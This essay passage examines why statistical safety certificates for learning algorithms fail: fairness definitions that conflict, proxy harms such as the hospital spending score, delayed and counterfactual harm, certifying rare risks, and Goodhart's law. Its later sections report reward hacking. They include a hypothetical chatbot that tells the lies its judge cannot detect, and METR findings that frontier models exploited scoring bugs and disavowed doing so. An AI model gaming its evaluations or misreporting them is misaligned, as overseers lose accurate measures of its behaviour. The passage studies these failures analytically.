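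Two of the five definitions on the buttons also conflict with each other. Suppose a new classifier has equal error rates at both schools and predicts success for 80 percent of the successful students and 10 percent of the others. The favorable share is then 52 percent at East and 31 percent at West, which breaks the 0.15 limit for demographic parity. Both constraints can still be met in this case, because each limit allows some gap between the schools. If the classifier gave favorable predictions to 30 percent of the unsuccessful students instead of 10 percent, the shares would be 60 and 45 percent and both constraints would hold. But the classifier would make three times as many false positive errors.

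*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a more troubling example from risk scores for defendants. Making the scores for Black defendants less accurate, while keeping the decision threshold fixed, could lower their false positive rate. False positive rates became equal across groups when those scores were barely better than random. If a user constrained only the gap in false positive rates, that solution would satisfy the constraint, and only the objective, which rewards accuracy, would count against it.

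So the user has to decide which error matters most in each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A university could use the same grade predictions to offer tutoring or to reject applicants, and each use would need a different constraint.

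### The decisions inside one constraint

Each of the main constraints in these experiments fits on one line, but each contains at least six decisions.

| Decision | Insulin | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Blood sugar below 108 mg/dL | Error in predicted grade |
| Weighting | Squared distance below 108 | All errors at face value, so opposites cancel |
| Threshold | No increase | A gap of 0.05 points |
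| Baseline | The doctor's original range | Equal mean errors |
| Groups | One patient | Men and women |
| δ | 0.05 | 0.05 |

None of these decisions requires a complete theory of human values. A doctor or an admissions officer could make each of them and defend it to colleagues. This counts against premise 3, that writing the constraint is as hard as alignment itself, at least for harms as familiar as these. But a user can make these decisions without noticing. Thomas and colleagues took the insulin objective from an earlier thesis on the same problem, and its penalty for low readings became the constraint.

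Thresholds are especially easy to adopt without a reason. A committee assembled by a California employment commission developed the 0.8 limit for disparate impact in 1971 to compare hiring rates. But the other four limits were illustrations, and Thomas and colleagues say the application should normally determine them. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, which aims to reproduce their results, gives the demographic parity limit as 0.2 instead of 0.15. A classifier with a true gap of 0.18 would be fair under the tutorial's limit but unfair under the original.

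The constraint requires only that the new range cause no more hypoglycemia than the doctor's original range. If the original range causes frequent hypoglycemia, the new one can cause just as much. But with this baseline, the doctor doesn't have to name an acceptable amount of hypoglycemia, which would be hard to do for a condition that treatment can't completely prevent.

Whoever chooses the groups in a constraint also decides whose results can be hidden in an average. Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers often show that a new bolus calculator works better across a population, even though it may work worse for some patients. Their own guarantee is for the individual whose data the algorithm used and doesn't carry over to the next patient. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took algorithms that enforce safety constraints during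 training and tested them on simulated diabetes patients unlike the ones they had trained on. Safety failures persisted across age groups, types of diabetes and families of algorithm. In the grades experiment, a constraint on men and women doesn't guarantee anything for poorer women as a group, or for students from a particular region.

δ may be the decision that users find hardest to interpret. Prinster and colleagues give "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as an example of something a user could specify. But that 5 percent is a rate of harm, which belongs in g, so the user still has to choose δ. Thomas and colleagues chose 0.05 for insulin because safety was critical, and then used 0.05 for grades as well. A stricter choice need not be ruinous: with Hoeffding's inequality, going from 0.05 to 0.001 takes about 2.3 times as much data for the same margin. The user also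 has to know how often the algorithm will run. Thomas and colleagues note that the tolerance applies to each run, so the bound on the chance of at least one failure in k runs is kδ. If a clinic updated a patient's settings every month with δ at 0.05, the guarantee would allow up to a 60 percent chance of at least one harmful change within a year.

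## Harms the data do not record

The insulin simulator gave Thomas and colleagues a blood sugar reading for every minute of the day, so they could compute any harm they chose to constrain. Most users have only the records an institution keeps for its own purposes. Those records may contain only a proxy for the harm, or stop before it happens. They may show one outcome when the harm is the difference between two. They may leave out the people who are hurt, or be far too short to contain a rare event.

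### Misrecorded harm: spending in place of illness

Many American health systems run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to predict who needs them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such program at a large academic hospital. Its software was typical of tools that, by industry estimates, score about 200 million people a year. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict what their care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

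Obermeyer and colleagues matched the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients received less care, so they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. The scores therefore understated Black patients' illness relative to White patients', even though they predicted spending accurately. In a simulation, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised Black patients' share of automatic enrollments from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

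Suppose the hospital had asked for a fairness certificate. A natural constraint would say that Black and White patients with the same score must go on to have similar costs, within 10 percent:

g(θ) = |C_B − C_W| / C_W − 0.1,

where C_B and C_W are the two groups' mean costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, a difference of 4.4 percent. At the median score the difference was 3 percent. With enough patients to make the margin small, a safety test would have certified the software. The same constraint computed on chronic conditions would have failed, with a difference of 26 percent.

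The standard definitions of fairness would have done no better. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the records and 17.7 percent of the patients above the cutoff, so about 4.5 percent of Black patients and 2.8 percent of White patients were above it. The gap is under 2 points, so demographic parity holds easily. The disparate impact requirement is not met, because the White rate is only 63 percent of the Black rate, but a hospital could meet it only by enrolling more White patients or fewer Black ones.

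This case casts some doubt on the idea that certification at least puts the problem where people can inspect it, because experts had looked at the choice to predict spending and thought it reasonable. A Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The case also casts some doubt on Celi's proposal that clinicians stay involved. Doctors here saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enroll, and 19.2 percent of the patients they enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent.

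The remedy is to record something closer to the harm. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The predictor trained on conditions was worse at forecasting spending, and its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs instead of 16.5. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. A target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

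Someone first had to suspect the measure and have medical records to check it against. The new target may also miss some illness, because a condition usually enters the records only after a patient sees a doctor. Black patients in the study were sicker but made fewer outpatient visits.

### Delayed harm: what happens after the loan

A rule can be fair on the day of the decision and do its damage later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled a bank that lends to people whose credit scores are above a cutoff. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is

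75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only when ρ is above two-thirds. The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when ρ is above 0.8. A bank that simply maximizes profit therefore lends only to people who can expect their scores to rise.

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. The Black group in the data had lower scores on average, so the bank has to lower its cutoff for Black applicants. Some of the new borrowers are poor risks, and one with a 60 percent chance of repaying loses 15 credit-score points on average. Using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that equal lending rates lowered the Black group's mean score, while maximizing profit or equalizing the lending rate among people who would repay did not. When a default cost the bank ten times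 what a repaid loan earned, the break-even repayment probability rose to 0.91, and the bank lent so cautiously that even equal lending rates did not lower the group's mean score.

A Seldonian algorithm with a demographic parity constraint would certify the damaging rule, because its data contain no later scores. But a user can't safely assume that fairness rules backfire. Liu and colleagues found that such rules lower the disadvantaged group's average score in fewer situations if the bank has been underestimating that group. They also assumed that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. *FairSense* (2025), which proposes simulating lending systems before deployment, however, describes a loop in which rejected applicants apply elsewhere and lose points with every credit inquiry.

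Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, prove that a fairer lending policy can also be better for the bank once each policy has changed the population it serves. Under a rule that never lowers any group's acceptance rate, this happens when disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point become less costly to the bank if they receive loans than if they are refused. They also found that the bank's accuracy can improve after deployment because applicants have become less able to repay, which can mislead anyone who uses accuracy to monitor the system.

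So the sign of the delayed effect depends on facts about borrowers that the original data lack. If the bank knew how loans change scores, it could constrain the change directly, but the 75 and 150 points are modeling assumptions. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, remove the need for such a model. Their Seldonian algorithm, ELF, uses records of what happened to people after an earlier classifier's decisions. The constraint is

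g(θ) = τ − E[I | group],

where I is the later outcome under the new classifier, such as an applicant's savings rate two years on, and τ is the lowest average the user will accept for the group.

The records contain outcomes under the old classifier, so ELF reweights them. Suppose the old classifier approved half of all applicants of a certain kind and the new one would approve 80 percent. Each approved applicant's outcome then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each rejected applicant's outcome gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average outcome under the new classifier. ELF then runs the usual safety test.

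This requires the bank to follow every applicant for two years, including those it turned away. The old classifier must have made its choices partly at random, with known probabilities, because a bank that never lent to low scorers has no record of what lending does to them. A given decision must affect a person in the same way whichever classifier made it. And the world must not have changed since the bank collected the data. This last assumption is strained here, as Weber and colleagues concede, because a longer delay means older data, and a certificate about effects over ten years would describe people who applied ten years ago.

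Relying on the old classifier's randomness can also require much more data. If the classifier approved a certain kind of applicant only once in a hundred times, a single approval could count a hundredfold. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the values, so keeping the same margin would take 10,000 times as much data. More randomness would fix this, but Valdrighi and colleagues point out that exploring in this way is ethically problematic when the decision is, say, whether to grant bail.

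Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, using a classifier to predict who would find a full-time job. The constraints required that neither Black nor White youth end up worse off than under the old classifier, each with δ set to 0.1. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that broke either constraint. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, which enforced the five standard definitions of fairness, broke the constraint for Black youth every time they returned a solution. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83 percent accurate, while its competitors were above 90 percent. With about 4,000 records, ELF returned a solution 91 percent of the time.

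But in this experiment, a formula generated each person's later outcome from the prediction and random noise. The experiment therefore supports ELF's statistical method and shows that certifying fairness today can fail to prevent a later harm, but it doesn't show that a foster-care agency could gather the records ELF needs.

### Counterfactual harm: worse off than otherwise

In ordinary speech, to harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula, and their opening example shows why no record contains it. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20. The patients divide up as follows:

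| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

Randomized trials of the two treatments would each find 50 percent survival without treatment and 80 percent with it, so any constraint computed from survival rates gives both treatments the same score. But of every 100 patients it treats, treatment 2 kills ten who would have lived without it, and Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. The trials cannot identify those ten patients because each patient is either treated or not, and nobody sees the other outcome.

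The insulin constraint can miss harms in the same way. Because it compares averages, it would permit a range that caused dangerous lows on days that would otherwise have gone well, as long as enough other days improved. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the more general point that a change with no average effect can still hurt a sizable group.

To calculate the harm exactly, Richens and colleagues assume a structural causal model, in which the action, the patient's circumstances and random factors determine each outcome. A user can then change the treatment while holding everything else that affects the outcome fixed. They also assume that no unobserved factor influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They applied the approach to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. If that model is right, a dose lower than the most effective one reduces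 expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent. But they accept that users are unlikely to have the true causal model in complex domains. Randomized data can't confirm it, because models that imply different harms can fit the same data perfectly.

A user can still bound the harm without the model. The share of patients whom a treatment kills can't exceed the share who die under treatment, or the share who would have survived without it. Here the smaller share is 20 percent, and the lower bound is zero. A user could write the upper bound into g and certify it with ordinary trial data. But if she would accept at most 5 percent, she gets NSF for both treatments, including the one that harms nobody. A larger trial would not help, because the 20 percent figure is already exact.

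Recording more about each patient may help. *What's the Harm?* derives the tightest possible bounds from whatever patient characteristics are available. Suppose a test can distinguish the mild form of the disease, which everyone survives untreated, from the severe form, which kills everyone untreated. If 80 percent of the mild cases survive treatment, we can conclude without a causal model that treatment killed the other 20 percent. Real tests rarely predict outcomes this well, and the bounds are wider when prediction is worse.

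A certificate is sometimes possible with further assumptions. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) consider software that helps people classify things by narrowing their choices. The software causes harm when it excludes the right answer for someone who would have found it alone. They use conformal risk control to keep how often this happens below a limit the user sets. In data from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between this kind of harm and accuracy.

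Sawant and Stensrud (2025) question whether users should constrain counterfactual harm at all. In *Counterfactual Harm*, they invent three options for tuberculosis patients and compare them two at a time, switching whenever at least as many patients gain as lose. This rule allows a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong antibiotics to weak ones, but at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. They would rather compare average outcomes, which can't produce a circular ranking and which a trial can estimate.

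Their objection matters for an algorithm that a clinic runs repeatedly, using the last solution as the baseline each time. It has less force against Richens and colleagues, who weigh how much each patient loses and compare every action with one fixed default. Each action therefore gets a single score, and a ranking by single scores can't be circular. Returning to averages also has a drawback, because the two treatments looked identical on average.

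### Diffuse harm: people outside the dataset

The manager judges misfiled mail by the trouble it causes her office. A job applicant whose letter goes unread suffers too, but the junk-mail filter's archive contains messages and nothing about the applicant's life. Sometimes the people affected don't appear in the data at all. Liu and colleagues mention the computer advertisements of the 1980s, which targeted men and so arguably contributed to the shortage of women in computing. An advertiser's records would have covered who saw the ads and whether they responded, but not the effect on the careers of women who never saw them.

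Adding these people to the data is difficult. Suppose a navigation app saves its drivers time by sending them down residential streets. The company could survey residents, but it also needs to know how noisy or dangerous their streets would be without the app. Because all residents of a town share the same traffic, the independent unit is the town rather than the person. If the company switches the app's shortcuts on in 100 randomly chosen towns and records whether accidents in each exceeded some limit, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is 12 percentage points. Interviewing more people in each town improves the measurement of that town but does not reduce the margin.

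Spillovers also undermine the guarantee for delayed effects. ELF assumes that what happens to a person depends on the decision about that person, whichever classifier made it. If a new classifier approves many more mortgages in one area and house prices rise, the old records no longer describe the effects of an approval or a refusal.

The town-by-town approach works only while some towns remain unaffected. A company that releases its product everywhere at once leaves no comparison group. An effect on the whole world, such as a change in the climate or in public trust, provides only one case to study.

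### Rare or irreversible harm: the arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a user wants to certify, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million uses. The best result she can hope for is a run of n independent trials with no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For the record to rule out a rate of one in a million, that chance has to be 5 percent or less:

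(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,995,731.

The test requires about 3 million trials, or about 3/p for a failure rate limit of p. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. A system that barely meets the limit will usually fail the test. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

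This calculation uses the exact probability of a clean record. With Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how small the rate is, she would need about 1.5 trillion trials. The t-test is dangerously permissive. It calculates its margin from the variation in the sample, so the margin is zero when there are no failures. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm that used a t-test here would certify any limit after two uneventful trials.

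Running three million trials is feasible for a junk-mail filter or other software that can run overnight, but not when a failed trial is itself the catastrophe. The required failure rate also falls as use grows. If a system will be used N times over its lifetime, and society wants at most a 1 percent chance that any use ends in disaster, the failure rate per use must be below about 0.01/N. Certifying that rate takes about 300N trials, or 300 for every time the system will be used.

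History doesn't contain enough trials to measure such a small risk either. There has been no nuclear attack in the roughly eighty years since 1945. Even if each year were an independent trial under constant conditions, which it isn't, this record would only show that the risk is below about 3.7 percent a year. The record is even weaker evidence about a disaster that would kill everyone, because people can only observe a history in which it hasn't happened.

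When harm is irreversible, people also lose the usual chance to recover from a failed guarantee. If a mail filter misfiles more mail than its certificate allows, the manager notices and goes back to the old filter, having lost only a few letters. The guarantee may fail in 5 percent of runs, and this is tolerable partly because someone can undo those failures.

Engineers can sometimes establish small failure rates with fewer trials. If an accident requires two safeguards to fail together, about 3,700 clean trials of each, at δ = 0.025 apiece, can show that each fails less than once in a thousand attempts. Multiplying the rates gives one in a million from 7,400 trials instead of 3 million. But this works only if the safeguards fail independently, and a power cut that disables both would probably not turn up in 7,400 trials. Testing the pair together would again take 3 million. Simulated trials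 are easier to run and their failures are harmless, but the resulting certificate applies to the simulator. Whether trials are real or simulated, the calculation is valid only if the system behaves in them as it will in use, which may not be true of advanced AI.

### What better records could fix

Whether a harm missing from the data is an engineering problem depends on whether a practical study could reveal it. Such a study was possible for the health-spending software, and the resulting changes removed most of the bias that the manufacturer had measured. A lender willing to wait could also measure a savings rate after two years, and researchers could count accidents in towns that don't use a navigation app. Even failures that happen once in a million times can be measured when each failure does little damage.

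No study can record both the outcome a patient had and the one they would have had under a different treatment, provide an unaffected world for comparison, or repeat a catastrophe several million times. Delayed effects pose the same problem when conditions change before the outcome arrives. Any certificate that rests on data alone has these limits, so replacing Seldonian algorithms with another statistical method would not remove them.

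This distinction divides premise 3 into two cases. The premise is that writing g for serious harms is as hard as alignment itself. Where better records would help, writing g takes only money, patience and knowledge of the field, as choosing a new target for the hospital software did. Where they wouldn't help, the difficulty is often finding a statistic that the safety test can compute from data, rather than putting the constraint into words. A user can clearly state "nobody dies who would have lived without treatment" or "no nuclear war" in a line, but neither sentence provides such a statistic.

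She then has to either rely on a causal model that the safety test doesn't check or constrain something she can count, such as near misses instead of accidents. Even if near misses tracked accidents well for years, that relationship may not hold once an algorithm starts choosing solutions by how few near misses they produce.

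## When the algorithm optimizes against a proxy

A hospital that limits near misses to prevent accidents is using a proxy constraint, which limits a measurable stand-in for the actual harm. Some solutions will pass the safety test because they cause few accidents, and others because their accidents happen without near misses first, and the algorithm has no way to distinguish them.

### What held-out data can catch

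Held-out data catch overfitting, which is why the junk-mail filter was tested on new messages. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that overfitting is a case of optimizing a proxy. The proxy is the score on a finite sample, while the real goal includes doing well on other cases, so testing on new cases exposes the difference.

New cases don't expose a difference between g and the harm, because the safety test scores them with the same g. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* has the same structure, since it certifies the scores of a cost model. If a chatbot has learned to phrase harmful answers so that a judge doesn't flag them, it will do the same on the held-out questions. Its low flag rate is a stable property of the chatbot rather than luck, and the safety test correctly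 confirms it.

### An example with two kinds of lie

A company trains a chatbot to sell subscriptions, and the chatbot sometimes lies. The company's judge model flags every answer with a lie about the price (harm A), because it has the price list, but only one in ten answers with a lie about a rival's product (harm B). It never flags an honest answer. Both kinds of lie raise sales by the same amount, and no answer contains more than one lie. The company's constraint is that at most 5 percent of answers may be flagged.

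If a is the share of answers with a price lie and b the share with a rival lie, measured and actual harm are

M = a + 0.1b and H = a + b.

A chatbot that tells both lies equally often has M = 0.55H, so the 5 percent limit allows about 9.1 percent actual harm. The company might discover this 4-point measurement gap and accept it.

An algorithm that maximizes sales need not keep that mix. A lie about price uses ten times as much of the 5 percent allowance as a lie about a rival and sells no more subscriptions. The best solution under the constraint therefore includes only lies about rivals, and half of its answers can be lies. The gap has grown from 4 points to 45 with the same judge and limit. The algorithm only has to compare candidates by their sales and flags for this to happen; it needs no concept of a rival or a judge.

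The safety test adds a sampling margin, which lowers the flagged rate that can pass. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, the ceilings are:

| Held-out answers | Highest flagged rate that passes | Actual harm, equal mix | Actual harm, rival lies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none (NSF) | none | none |
| 1,000 | 1.13% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.78% | 6.9% | 37.8% |
| 100,000 | 4.61% | 8.4% | 46.1% |
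| No sampling error | 5% | 9.1% | 50% |

More data can therefore raise actual harm. In the earlier example, where the judge missed half of the harm, more data changed only whether a fixed chatbot passed. Here it also changes which chatbot the algorithm picks, because candidate selection can predict that a chatbot with a higher flagged rate will pass, and so choose one that sells more.

This does not justify using small test sets. A small set limits lies about rivals only because its wide margin limits everything, including lies about prices, which the judge measures perfectly. With fewer than about 600 answers, the algorithm returns nothing. The sampling margin gives some incidental protection against harm the judge misses, but it shrinks as the test set grows, regardless of how much harm the judge misses.

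### When the example applies

This problem arises only if the objective rewards the harm. If lies didn't raise sales, the chatbot might still tell some by mistake, but the search wouldn't push it toward the ones the judge misses, and more data would just improve the estimate of the flagged rate. The reward can be indirect, though. Thomas and colleagues' insulin objective penalizes low blood sugar, but it could still reward a dose that causes it. If a patient's sensor failed every night, a larger evening dose could reduce the recorded highs after dinner while the lows it caused went unrecorded, so the larger dose would score better on both the objective and the constraint.

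There also has to be a route to the harm that the measure mostly misses. If the judge caught 55 percent of both kinds of lie, the algorithm would gain nothing by switching between them, and actual harm would stay at or below 9.1 percent. In general, if the judge flags every kind of harm at a rate of at least r, then a limit of τ on flagged answers gives

H ≤ τ / r.

The guarantee depends on the lowest recording rate, and the average rate on last year's answers is little help. The constraint also has to bind. If the chatbot that sells best is flagged on only 1 percent of its answers, raising the ceiling from 3.78 to 4.61 percent changes nothing.

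### Goodhart's law and its variants

This problem is commonly called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it that call for different responses.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure equals the goal plus random error, because picking the highest score also favors errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point on the measure brings half a point of the goal on average. In this case, the user gets less of the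 goal than a high score suggests, but a higher score never makes the expected result worse, and a user who knows the noise distribution can correct for the difference.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the gauge's range. The sales chatbot is mostly a case of this. The flag rate of 55 percent of all lies held for chatbots that told both kinds of lie equally often, and the algorithm moved to a chatbot that didn't.

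Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something between it and the goal. If the company banned figures because flagged answers usually contained one, flags would fall, but the chatbot could still mislead people about the price in words. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. A sales manager on commission who taught the chatbot claims the judge couldn't check would be doing something similar.

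El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, or how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does damage. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, and optimizing the measure can then be counterproductive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies the effects by strength in a more general setting that doesn't require the goal and the discrepancy to be independent.

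### How a few bad solutions become the likely choice

*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) shows why the rarity of exploitative solutions gives a user little protection. In the paper, an AI picks whichever business strategy has the highest apparent return. A small share of the strategies are unethical, meaning that customers or regulators may punish the firm if they find out. The apparent return leaves out this penalty, so the unethical strategies look better on average than they are, and their returns vary more.

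The researchers compare the odds of picking an unethical strategy this way with the odds of picking one at random. If 5 percent of strategies are unethical and optimization multiplies the odds by ten, the chance of choosing one is about 35 percent. If only 1 percent are unethical, the chance is still about 9 percent.

The multiplier depends on how returns are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and unethical strategies have any systematic advantage, the multiplier grows without limit as the number of strategies grows, and the choice becomes almost certain to be unethical. If extreme returns are common, the multiplier settles at (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread of unethical returns and ν is smaller when extremes are more common. With ν = 7, an extra spread of 5 percent multiplies the odds by 1.4, and one of 50 percent by 17.

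This is consistent with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that heavy tails make things worse, because their tail is in the error of the measure, whereas Beale and colleagues' tail is in the returns of all strategies, good and bad. A small unearned advantage often decides which strategy wins when returns are bunched together, but it seldom does when a few strategies have enormous returns for ordinary reasons.

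For a Seldonian algorithm, what matters is the share of harmful solutions among those that can pass the safety test. Because the test screens out solutions with measured harm, the harmful ones that remain are mainly those whose harm the measure misses. Beale and colleagues assume independent returns, but real solutions resemble their neighbors, so the paper's numbers are rough.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

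In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe to optimize regardless of how the search proceeds. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that the true goal ranks higher. A tie in either ranking doesn't count as a disagreement.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose owner values cleaning each room equally. A reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. It gives nothing for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

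The result changes once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on the toss of a coin earns half a point on average from the attic-and-bedroom reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns none, although it does twice as much good. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value.

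The idea behind the proof is easiest to see for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Mixing the best policy and the worst in every proportion gives a scale from 0 to 100. Every other policy has a place on this scale by the proxy and a place by the goal. If a policy is at 60 by the proxy and at 40 by the goal, the mixture at 50 is worse than that policy by the proxy but better by the goal, so the proxy is hackable. To rule out such cases, every policy must have the same place by both measures, which means the proxy and the goal rank all policies alike.

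For a finite set of policies, a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists. This result can apply in practice, since the insulin experiment had only 27 candidate ranges. But the theorem doesn't help a user find such a proxy, and a neural network has far more possible settings. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts a pair of policies as a failure even if no search would ever find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. A good proxy correlates with the goal under some existing policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a policy worse than the existing one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove when a corrected reward function avoids hacking.

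Skalse and colleagues list constrained learning among the alternatives to maximizing a reward. A constraint can be gamed too, as the sales chatbot shows, but it requires less of its measure than an objective does. The number of flags ranks a chatbot that lies about prices in 2 percent of its answers below one that lies about rivals in 10 percent, so the measure is hackable when used as a ranking. But if a company accepts 5 percent actual harm, a limit of 0.5 percent on flags would exclude every unacceptable chatbot, even though the ranking among those that pass would still be wrong.

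This bears on premise 3, that writing g is as hard as alignment. A user whose algorithm exploits g must know how the measure behaves on every solution the search might find, much more than the doctor needed to know to write a constraint on blood sugar. But requiring a minimum recording rate is enough.

### Early experiments with reward models

Researchers first measured the problem carefully in language models trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to score highly on the reward model. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held out 10 percent and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models,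 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For the simplest method, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes best, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, all of the gain is gone, and beyond it the formula predicts answers worse than the original model's. The researchers had fitted the formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted a later run with n up to 60,000. Noise alone couldn't explain the fall, since regressional Goodhart with bell curves never produces one. They attribute it mainly to the extremal kind.

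Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Adding comparisons improves the measure itself, so it doesn't produce the perverse result in the sales example, which comes from running a fixed measure on more held-out answers. A larger language model didn't over-optimize more, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes in their main comparison and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose.

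In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to keep training from pushing proxy scores too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, and scored its replies on how well they matched the wording and the intent of a reference reply. They used the average of other text-quality measures as a stand-in for true quality. As training raised either score, this average rose up to a "proxy point" and then fell. Constraining the algorithm to bring each score to its proxy point and hold it there produced better text than maximizing a weighted sum of the scores.

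Setting the thresholds 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results. The thresholds also depended on each other because the two scores were correlated, so the best pair differed from the thresholds found for each score separately. All of the methods needed some access to the true measure to find the thresholds. A constraint on a proxy worked here because the researchers could check the proxy against that measure.

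### Frontier models and their tests

Later models can exploit a measure deliberately. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described models that exploited bugs in the scoring code of programming tasks. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's comparison of prompts, in which the rate of hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt, 70 percent with "Please do not reward hack", and 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. The differences may be noise, but neither request made the behavior rare.

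A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the same attempts gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

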